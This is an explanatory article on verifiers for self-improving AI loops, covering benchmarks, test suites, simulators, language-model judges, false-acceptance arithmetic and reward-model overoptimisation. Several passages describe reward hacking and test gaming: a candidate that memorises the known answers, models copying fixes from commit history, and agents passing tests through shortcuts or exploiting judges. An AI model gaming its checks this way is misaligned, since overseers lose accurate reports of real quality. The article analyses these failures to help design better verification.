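# Verifiers for self-improving AI systems: metrics, simulators and language-model judges, and how they are gamed

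## The improvement loop and why it needs a verifier

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs. Most such systems propose changes, something scores them, and the changes that score well become the starting point for the next round. This cycle is called an improvement loop. Each proposed change or output is a candidate. It can be a program, a prompt, a set of model weights, a single answer, or a whole agent, meaning a language model that pursues a goal using tools over many steps. The verifier is whatever scores the candidates.

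Researchers wrote about self-improving machines for decades before anyone could build one, and most of the practical work is very recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them dated from 2026, though the search favoured new work. The survey defines self-improvement as getting better according to some evaluator, and it traces the field's typical failures to that dependence on an evaluator. People run an improvement loop to achieve a true objective, but the verifier can usually measure only a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to score.

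### One cycle of a loop

Suppose a small program reads supplier invoices and extracts the payment due date. The accounts department has 200 old invoices marked with the correct dates, and the current program gets 150 right.

A language model reads the program, looks at a few of its failures and writes three edited versions. A script then runs each version on all 200 invoices and counts the correct dates: 148, 157 and 163. The third version has the highest count and beats the current program, so it replaces that program, and 163 becomes the count to beat in the next cycle. The rule that decides whether a new version replaces the current program is the acceptance gate. A stricter gate could require a gain of at least ten correct dates.

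An improvement loop can keep more than the single best version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, stores successful versions in an archive so that later edits can build on them. Researchers at Meta and several universities extended this design, and progress stalled when they removed the archive, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*.

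Suppose the language model writes a fourth version that stores the 200 known dates in a table. It scores 200 out of 200 but fails on every invoice that arrives next month. The true objective was to get the dates right on those new invoices, but the scoring script only counts matches on old ones, and the loop as described has no step that would reject this candidate.

The same cycle can improve prompts, answers or model weights. If the program is a single call to a language model, the candidates can be different wordings of the prompt. The loop can also choose among answers without changing the system. For example, the model reads a difficult invoice ten times, and a check against the supplier's payment terms picks one reading. To change the weights, the operators collect the readings that passed the check and train the model on them. STaR, an early method for teaching models to reason, works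 this way. The model writes many chains of reasoning, it is trained on those that reach the correct answer, and the process repeats.

These cases differ most in how long a mistake lasts. Chen and colleagues point out that a bad answer disappears when the session ends and engineers can roll back a bad weight update, but a corrupted routine in a library that many agents share will spread. A check that is good enough for picking one answer may be much too weak for approving permanent code.

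### What selection adds

The scoring step can determine whether the loop makes a system better or worse. Suppose one proposed edit in five gains three invoices and the other four lose two each. A system that keeps every edit changes by an average of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1 invoice per edit, so after fifty edits it would be about fifty invoices worse. Given the same proposals, a system with a perfect verifier, which rejects every harmful edit, gains an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 invoices per proposed edit and ends about thirty better. Without selection, performance follows a random walk whose direction depends on the quality of the average edit.

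A good enough proposer would make the average edit helpful and selection less urgent. Current evidence on that is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a test of "skills", written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them: those by human authors raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while those by language models gave no measurable gain. They also describe the Mirror Loop study, which put models from three providers through ten rounds of criticising and revising their own work with no outside check. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round got the revisions moving again. (That measure tracks how much the text changes, so it is better evidence of stagnation than of declining quality.)

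However, the same survey also reports that simple self-distillation, which trains a model on code sampled from the model itself, improves its code generation without a verifier, teacher or reward. How far such gains can go is still unknown. The sampling does exclude the model's least likely continuations, which could count as weak selection by the model's own confidence.

### From proof to measured scores

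The strictest verifier for a self-modifying system is a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a set of axioms and a proof searcher. The axioms describe how the hardware responds to each instruction, what the initial program is, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that the machine has to maximise. A typical choice is the expected sum of future rewards:

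u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's state, Env the state of its environment, r(t) the reward at time t, and T the end of the machine's life. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the code and a candidate proof that running this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When the searcher finds a valid proof, it runs the rewrite, which may also replace the searcher.

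"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber could show that the accepted change is globally optimal, not just a local optimum. The guarantee is relative to the axioms and utility function that people supplied.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements with no proof, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. People accept unproved improvements all the time, although Schmidhuber was not worried by the machine's limitation because he thought people could do little in such cases either. The accounts department has 200 examples, but a proof that the third invoice program beats the old one would need axioms about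 how suppliers will lay out next month's invoices, which nobody has.

Practical successors to the Gödel machine test changes instead of requiring proof that they help. The Darwin Gödel Machine measures their benefit on coding benchmarks, and AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering algorithms, scores candidate programs with automatic evaluators. Such a loop can accept far more changes than a Gödel machine could, including some that do harm.

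### Kinds of verifier

Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for checkers that are guaranteed to be sound, and call the rest judges. Using the term more broadly, for anything whose output determines what the loop keeps, makes it easier to compare builders' options.

A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, built before the loop starts. A standard example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. The model gets one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

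An executable metric is a score that comes from running code, such as a test suite, a timer, a loss function or the invoice script. A simulator is a program or model that stands in for a real environment or real users and returns the consequences of actions. In one of the Meta experiments, agents wrote reward functions for a four-legged robot, and a physics simulation determined how well the robot then moved. A language-model judge is a language model prompted or specially trained to score or compare outputs. Checking with a simulator or judge is soft verification, because the result is informative but can be wrong.

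| | Who supplies the cases | Can it score new outputs? | Cost per verdict | How it errs | Can it change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static benchmark | Its builders, in advance | Only attempts at its own tasks | Usually low, after an expensive build | Wrong answer keys, leaked tasks, a ceiling | Only by becoming a new version |
| Executable metric | Whoever writes the tests or gathers the data | Yes, if the candidate runs | From milliseconds to hours of computing | Misses behaviour that no test covers, or rejects correct work that the tests did not foresee | Yes, by editing the tests |
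| Simulator | The simulator, as the candidate acts | Yes, including unforeseen actions | One simulated episode or more | Wherever it departs from the real world | Yes, by refitting it to new data |
| Language-model judge | Anyone with outputs to compare | Yes, including prose | Often one model call | Bias towards long answers or its own style, limits of its competence | Yes, through a new prompt or model |

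The rows overlap, because a benchmark needs a scoring rule and that rule can be any of the others. A benchmark doesn't need stored answers, either. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, and requires the AI to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Five systems were tested with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored zero. This benchmark would be a very trustworthy verifier for an improvement loop, but it would be almost useless because nearly every candidate would tie at zero.

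Running code can also take more compute than asking a learned reviewer. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build self-improving coding agents, note that a test run requires the agent's whole session of edits and tool calls, whereas asking a learned reviewer takes a single query by default.

### Putting a benchmark inside the loop

A benchmark becomes a verifier once its score is used to decide which candidates to keep. The tasks stay the same, but their errors can now affect that choice.

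SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, contained a task whose description specified a single space while its hidden test required two. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites this as a test that fails correct work. The flaw makes little difference when comparing finished models, because each model that follows the instructions loses only one task. In an improvement loop, a candidate that happens to print two spaces scores higher than one that follows the instructions, so the loop keeps it and builds on it.

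The winner's score also tends to overstate its ability. Suppose 100 candidates would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and each is tested on 100 questions. Each score has a typical error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best candidate will score around 62 by luck alone. To measure the real gain, the operators need a held-out set of cases that the loop never uses for selection.

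A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software that supplies its prompts and tools, called the scaffold or harness. Many improvement loops edit this software. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a larger gap on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, where GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with the standard one. So a loop that starts from a crude harness and gains ten points may only have caught up with an ordinary one. Judging such a gain requires knowing what the same model scores in a good existing harness.

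### Why static benchmarks run out

A verifier is saturated when it gives nearly all candidates the same high score and no longer ranks them. This can happen quickly, as it did with FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025 as a harder level for the strongest models. The best score at launch was about 5%, and models had solved only three of the 50 problems across all runs, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch wrote at the time that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

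The first and last figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Changes to 19 of the 50 problems cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points, but they show that even expert-made tasks need repair. Epoch also corrected the grader in January and then re-graded earlier runs, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

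For a wider view, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks. They count a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed. Their index compares the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty expected from a test of n questions:

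SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

An S near 1 means the gap between scores is too small to distinguish from noise. Scores of 95% and 92% on 400 questions give an S of about 0.86, which is in the "high" band. The same scores on 10,000 questions give an S of about 0.48, which is "moderate".

On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The formula uses √n where ordinary statistics would use n, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. With n, the 400-question example drops from 0.86 to 0.05, and in the study's own check only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed, so it deserves more trust than the count.

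Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so, though part of the size effect is built into the formula. Private test sets gave no visible protection, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy does not help. Akhtar and colleagues also stress that saturation can be good news, because if the benchmark was valid, the models may have mastered the task.

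In an improvement loop, the trouble probably starts earlier than these figures suggest. Successive candidates often differ by a single edit, so the gaps between them are smaller than those between rival companies' models, and a benchmark that can still separate those models may no longer separate the candidates. In experiments by Iacob and colleagues, long searches with a fixed evaluation stalled because every candidate in a strong population looked about the same. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore replaces its evaluators as the agents improve.

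Public benchmarks are also subject to contamination, where tasks and solutions end up in training data and a model can score by recall. In February 2026, OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published 18 months earlier, citing leaked solutions and flawed tests (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

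OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Top scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, based on two reviews. AI agents, with a human researcher making the final call, found 27.4% broken, and five experienced developers found 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it and did not name a replacement.

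Contamination can come from the loop itself as well as from the internet. In the invoice example, the language model looks at failed cases before it proposes edits. If it also sees the correct dates, it could build the lookup table within a few cycles.

Many tasks have no benchmark. Iacob and colleagues observe that no script can check whether prose is well written. Most of the work people would like to automate has no unit test. A company could commission a benchmark for its customer letters, but it would still have to decide what should score each letter.

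### An ordering of signals

Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from most to least reliable. Proof checkers and type systems come first because they are sound by construction. A loop can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof, although someone still has to check that the theorem states what people wanted. Execution, which includes tests, compilers and benchmarks, comes second. It is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges come third because they are limited by their own competence and the system being improved may learn to exploit them. The model's own confidence, or its agreement with itself across several attempts, comes last. It takes almost no extra compute and is the easiest signal to game.

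Simulators are hard to place in this order. Like test suites, they produce verdicts by running code, but those verdicts are only as reliable as the code's model of the world.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues observe that demonstrated self-improvement tends to be stronger where the signal ranks higher. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, for instance, use signals from the top two levels. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, rightly, because they are comparing different systems on different tasks, and the tasks with good checkers are mostly mathematics and programming, which may suit language models for other reasons. Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues also identify feedback quality and independent validation as central constraints in a second survey with the same main title, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026).

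A strong signal is not enough either. Chen and colleagues report training a model on code with a pass-or-fail reward that was always correct. The model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods for limiting how far the weights move did not prevent the collapse.

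## How accurate a verifier must be

Almost every improvement loop uses a verifier that is sometimes wrong. How much error a loop can tolerate depends on how many candidates it searches, how rare good ones are, and whether the verifier's errors cluster among the highest scores.

### The generation-verification gap

A useful verifier favours candidates that are better than average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the size of this advantage the generation-verification gap:

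gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates outputs, g is the verifier, and J is expected true quality. The verifier gives each output a score û, and the function w turns that score into a weight, so f[w(û)] is the generator's output distribution after reweighting. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, and the gap is the average quality of accepted outputs minus the average quality of all outputs.

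Suppose a language model reads due dates from invoices and gets 60% of them right. A check passes 90% of the correct readings and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 readings, 54 correct and 12 wrong ones pass, so 82% of the accepted readings are correct, a gap of 22 points over the model's original 60%. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest possible improvement. Here that is 22 out of 40 points, or 0.55.

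The gap is always positive if the weights correlate positively with true quality on every task. For a pass-or-fail check, this means the check passes good candidates more often than bad ones.

Many models fail even this test when they check their own work. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models Song and colleagues tried solved some of the problems but had a positive gap with almost none of the checking methods. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for models of every size. On small Sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering its answers with its own checks added 17 percentage points. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. For some checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

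The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when models of any size trained on their own filtered answers. The models became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large batch of attempts, perhaps because their checks had rejected rare correct answers. Some of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format, which is worth ruling out before attributing the improvement to better reasoning.

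A similar condition applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded outputs more likely. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), verifier errors mostly just slow learning as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of good outputs than of bad ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that with 5% errors in both directions, the model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892, compared with 0.869 at 30% errors and 0.781 at 50%. At 50% the verdicts are random, so the 0.781 must come from something else, such as what the model could already do. Measured from that baseline, the gain with 30% errors was about a fifth smaller than with 5% errors, though most settings had only one run.

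Random errors are the least harmful kind, because no feature of a candidate makes them more likely. A real test suite, by contrast, passes the same faulty program every time, so training can make such programs more common.

A positive gap means only that accepted candidates beat the average candidate, but an improvement loop needs them to beat the current version.

### False acceptance and base rates

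Suppose 2% of proposed edits are real improvements, and the verifier passes 90% of good edits and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 edits, 20 are good and 18 of them pass. The other 980 are bad and 49 of them pass. The loop accepts 67 edits, and only 27% of those are good. If the false acceptance rate is 20%, 196 bad edits pass and the share of good ones drops to 8%. In general:

share of accepted edits that are good = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

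Here π is the share of proposed edits that are good, t is the true acceptance rate and f is the false acceptance rate.

Accepting all 20 good edits would raise the share of accepted edits that are good only from 27% to 29%. For half of the accepted edits to be good, the false acceptance rate must fall to about 1.8%, and for 90% to be good, it must fall to about 0.2%.

Whether the original loop still makes progress depends on how much harm the bad edits do. If a good edit gains three invoices and a bad one loses two, the 67 accepted edits gain 54 invoices and lose 98, so the system gets worse even though its verifier is right about 95% of the time. The gap is positive here too, because the average proposed edit loses 1.9 invoices and the average accepted one loses 0.7. This loop would break even at a false acceptance rate of about 2.8%. If the bad edits were harmless, the same verifier would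 be accurate enough, and its mistakes would only add clutter.

The base rate of good edits will usually fall as a system improves, because the easy gains are found first. If only 0.5% of edits are good and a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones, 8% of the edits it passes will be good. So a verifier that worked well early in a run can become inadequate later, even if its error rates stay the same.

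A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose another verifier with the same error rates examines the 67 accepted edits. It accepts about 16 good ones and two or three bad ones, so 87% of the edits that pass both checks are good. Lu (2026) proves in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a majority vote of N independent checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18) if each check is right at least two-thirds of the time. Lu points out that this bound does not apply to correlated calls to a judge.

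Judges' errors can be highly correlated. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of correct answers rose proportionally less, from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra calls gained essentially nothing. On graduate-level science questions, nine calls helped by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

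Combining checks that work differently is more promising. When Song and colleagues required answers to pass three differently designed checks, all run by the same 72-billion-parameter model, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. That gain is far smaller than independent checks would give.

### Searching until something passes

More candidates cannot make up for false acceptance. Suppose a loop draws N candidates for a task and picks at random among those that pass. Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a correct one is

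(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that a candidate is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. With the original rates, a is 1.8% and s is 6.7%. Ten candidates give a 13% chance of success and fifty give 26%, but no number can exceed a/s, which is the same 27% as before. With no false acceptances, fifty candidates would give 60% and two hundred would give 97%.

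Tasks also differ in difficulty, and a pass that comes after many failures deserves suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that a passing answer is wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the chance of a correct answer, ε the false acceptance rate and ρ the overall pass rate. Assuming that every correct answer passes, if one attempt in twenty passes and the false acceptance rate is 2%, about 39% of passing answers are wrong. When human experts rechecked passing answers, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts the problem had needed.

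When models write code, this effect can make it best to stop sampling early. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the verifier and a much larger test suite to check whether programs were actually correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they drew. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computing.

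False rejections matter more when there are very few candidates. Iyengar reports that a coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. Filtering those attempts through a language-model verifier lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches and there was nothing to replace them. Iyengar's proposed method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more. False rejections do less harm in a loop that edits an existing system, because the loop still has the current version.

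### Picking the best of N

Many loops rank candidates by score and keep the top one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out the true gain when scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ now stand for the correlation between them. A candidate's quality G is then related to its score P by

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

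where Z is noise that is independent of the score. Choosing the highest P reveals nothing about Z, which therefore averages zero in the winner. So

expected quality of the winner = ρ × expected maximum of N draws

The table gives the gain in standard deviations of true quality. Its last column describes a verifier that is perfect except for a rare fault, explained below.

| Candidates | Perfect verifier | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect, but 1 in 1,000 gets a false top score |
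| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

If a verifier's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a score 2.51 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 1.25 standard deviations above average. Choosing repeatedly on the same test set lowers the correlation further, because candidates start to fit its particular cases.

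Compensating for an inaccurate verifier by searching harder takes many more candidates. A verifier whose scores have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with true quality needs roughly 600 candidates to match what a perfect one achieves with 10. A simpler rule, N^(1/ρ²), where N is the number of candidates the perfect verifier uses, gives 10,000. But it only holds for very large N, and Reddy M and Karmakar warn that it greatly overstates the number needed at practical sizes.

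They also found that the formula predicts real verifiers badly. In one test with small synthetic programs, a learned verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 0.32 of a perfect verifier's result with 4,096 candidates. Some language-model judges had a correlation of 0.12 but achieved 0.74 with 32 candidates, because they were good at picking out the best answers. A correlation across all candidates is weak evidence of how well a verifier judges the few it scores highest, and the selected answer always comes from those few. Anyone measuring a verifier for this purpose should collect trusted labels for its highest-scoring candidates as well as for a random sample.

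### Rare errors that take over

The normal distribution makes extreme errors very unlikely. Suppose instead that a timer used to reward fast programs is perfect except that one program in 1,000, regardless of its quality, triggers a fault and gets a recorded time of zero. With 10 candidates, the fault hardly matters. With 10,000, some program almost certainly triggers it and wins, so the winner is no better than a random candidate. The last column of the table shows the true gain rising, then falling to zero.

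*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of this. It models the score as true quality plus an independent error, and selects candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then the gain in expected quality from selection eventually shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, because a very high score is almost always due to a huge error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead keeps rising with the threshold.

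A common safeguard is to penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty alone does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed, because a tiny change in behaviour can occasionally produce enormous scores while incurring almost no penalty. Capping the score prevents this. In the timer example, treating all scores more than two standard deviations above average as tied would hold the gain near 2.3 for any large number of candidates.

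Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring but weak evidence about other verifiers. The light-tailed result also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

### Overoptimisation curves

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect on models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against these proxies, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

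It rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. The curves depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. For picking the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward R followed these formulas:

Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

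The constant α describes how much the optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 (made-up values), the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold reward of 1.25, where d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. The reward is 1.18 with 100 answers and 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked that it still held for n up to 60,000.

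Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the downturn in gold reward, because with such noise a higher proxy reward always means a higher gold reward on average. The proxies must have had worse errors, such as overvaluing features that become common only under heavy optimisation.

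Later work has found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the rise and fall with programs, measuring the true score by running them. The true score of a learned verifier's picks peaked when it chose among around 512 candidates and then dropped, but in a richer set of programs it levelled off, so a decline is not inevitable. When they trained a language model by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, the proxy reward climbed while the reward from running the code fell by 90%.

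Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the picture. They find that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Since K is close to ln N for best-of-N selection, the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain itself grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth, and the formula fitted well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

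### Stronger generators make less obvious errors

A verifier's false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the wrong answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

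Judges were more likely to reject correct answers when the problem was hard. They often solved the problem themselves for comparison and got it wrong.

Unit tests show the same relationship with generator strength. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed HumanEval's original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o.

This result is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a weak generator is right 30% of the time, a strong one is right 80% of the time, and a judge passes 95% of correct answers from either. If the judge also passes 32% of the weak generator's errors and 83% of the strong one's, then 56% of the weak generator's accepted answers are correct, against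 82% of the strong one's. The judge has therefore raised accuracy by 26 percentage points for the weak generator but only 2 for the strong one.

In an improvement loop, this means that a verifier can lose its value because the generator improves. Recalibration sometimes fixes this. Iyengar tested 19 reward models with a fixed passing score, and 16 of them passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators. When the passing score was adjusted so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 still did so, about as many as expected by chance. A pass-or-fail test suite can't be recalibrated this way because it has no passing score to adjust.

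Most of these experiments used old models, and newer reviewers may catch errors that those models missed. But *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026), a study of coding agents, found no reliable reviewer among the models it tested. The lenient ones accepted most wrong code, and the strict ones rejected about half of the correct code.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for self-improvement rests on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this idea. The computational version comes from complexity theory. For example, a filled-in Sudoku grid is quick to check, but large puzzles are believed to have no fast general solving method. The factual version is that people and models can recognise a name they cannot recall. The aesthetic version is that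 a reader can appreciate great prose without being able to write it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the advantage of checking is especially large in creative work, because the writer has to search for something both good and new, while the judge does not have to search.

Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap between the two abilities shrank as both improved. After an update replaced an answer, the models produced the new one but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

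Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia. One likely reason is that they asked models to sort their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers. A model that believes London is the capital of France may easily reject "Banana" and still accept "London". Verifiers in an improvement loop mostly face the harder task of rejecting answers like "London", since the candidates are often the generator's best guesses.

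Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that coding agents now produce complex software easily, and that checking it reliably has become harder than producing it. Users rarely state everything they want, and often discover a requirement only when they see a program that violates it. Training then widens the difference between what the verifier measures and what the user wanted, because the model learns to exploit that difference.

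The complexity argument depends on having a complete statement of what counts as a solution, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. A request for a booking website lacks such a statement, unlike a Sudoku puzzle, so the checker first has to work out what the user meant. Both sides can therefore be right about different tasks. The smaller models failed on Sudoku, so even a complete statement may not be enough for a weak checker.

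There is stronger evidence that checking work has become the bottleneck than that it has become harder than producing the work. The Qwen Team shows that imperfect verifiers fail under training, including in an experiment where coding agents passed tests through shortcuts, but this does not compare the difficulty of checking and producing the same piece of work.

Designers can also make the checking task smaller. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a team of agents in which the verifier receives one specific claim, the evidence for it and the relevant requirement, instead of solving the whole problem again. Finding a missing citation or a contradicted claim takes much less work than writing a report. However, such a check can easily miss a problem that no individual claim mentions.

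### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

The Qwen Team proposes three criteria for a verifier. Scalability means that it can judge all the candidates with the resources available. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent its verdicts reflect. Robustness means that its verdicts stay accurate on unusual or adversarial candidates, and as the generator keeps improving against the verifier.

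In the team's view, most existing verifiers meet only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and relatively robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and can assess more of the intent, but a model learns to exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. These labels are rough, since a language-model judge that accepts half of the wrong answers it is given, like those in Iyengar's mathematics data, is not very faithful even before anyone optimises against it.

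A single accuracy figure can be misleading because faithfulness and robustness need different tests. Measuring the false acceptance rate on ordinary candidates mainly tests faithfulness. To test robustness, the builder has to measure the rate again on the highest-scoring candidates from a long search, and again after the generator improves.

Combining verifiers can make up for some of their individual weaknesses. If an expert needs ten minutes per edit, reviewing 1,000 edits takes 167 hours. With the 5% verifier from earlier as a first filter, the expert sees only 67 edits and finishes in about 11 hours. The filter wrongly rejects two of the 20 good edits, and the expert has a chance to catch the 49 bad ones it lets through.

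## Scoring candidates by running code

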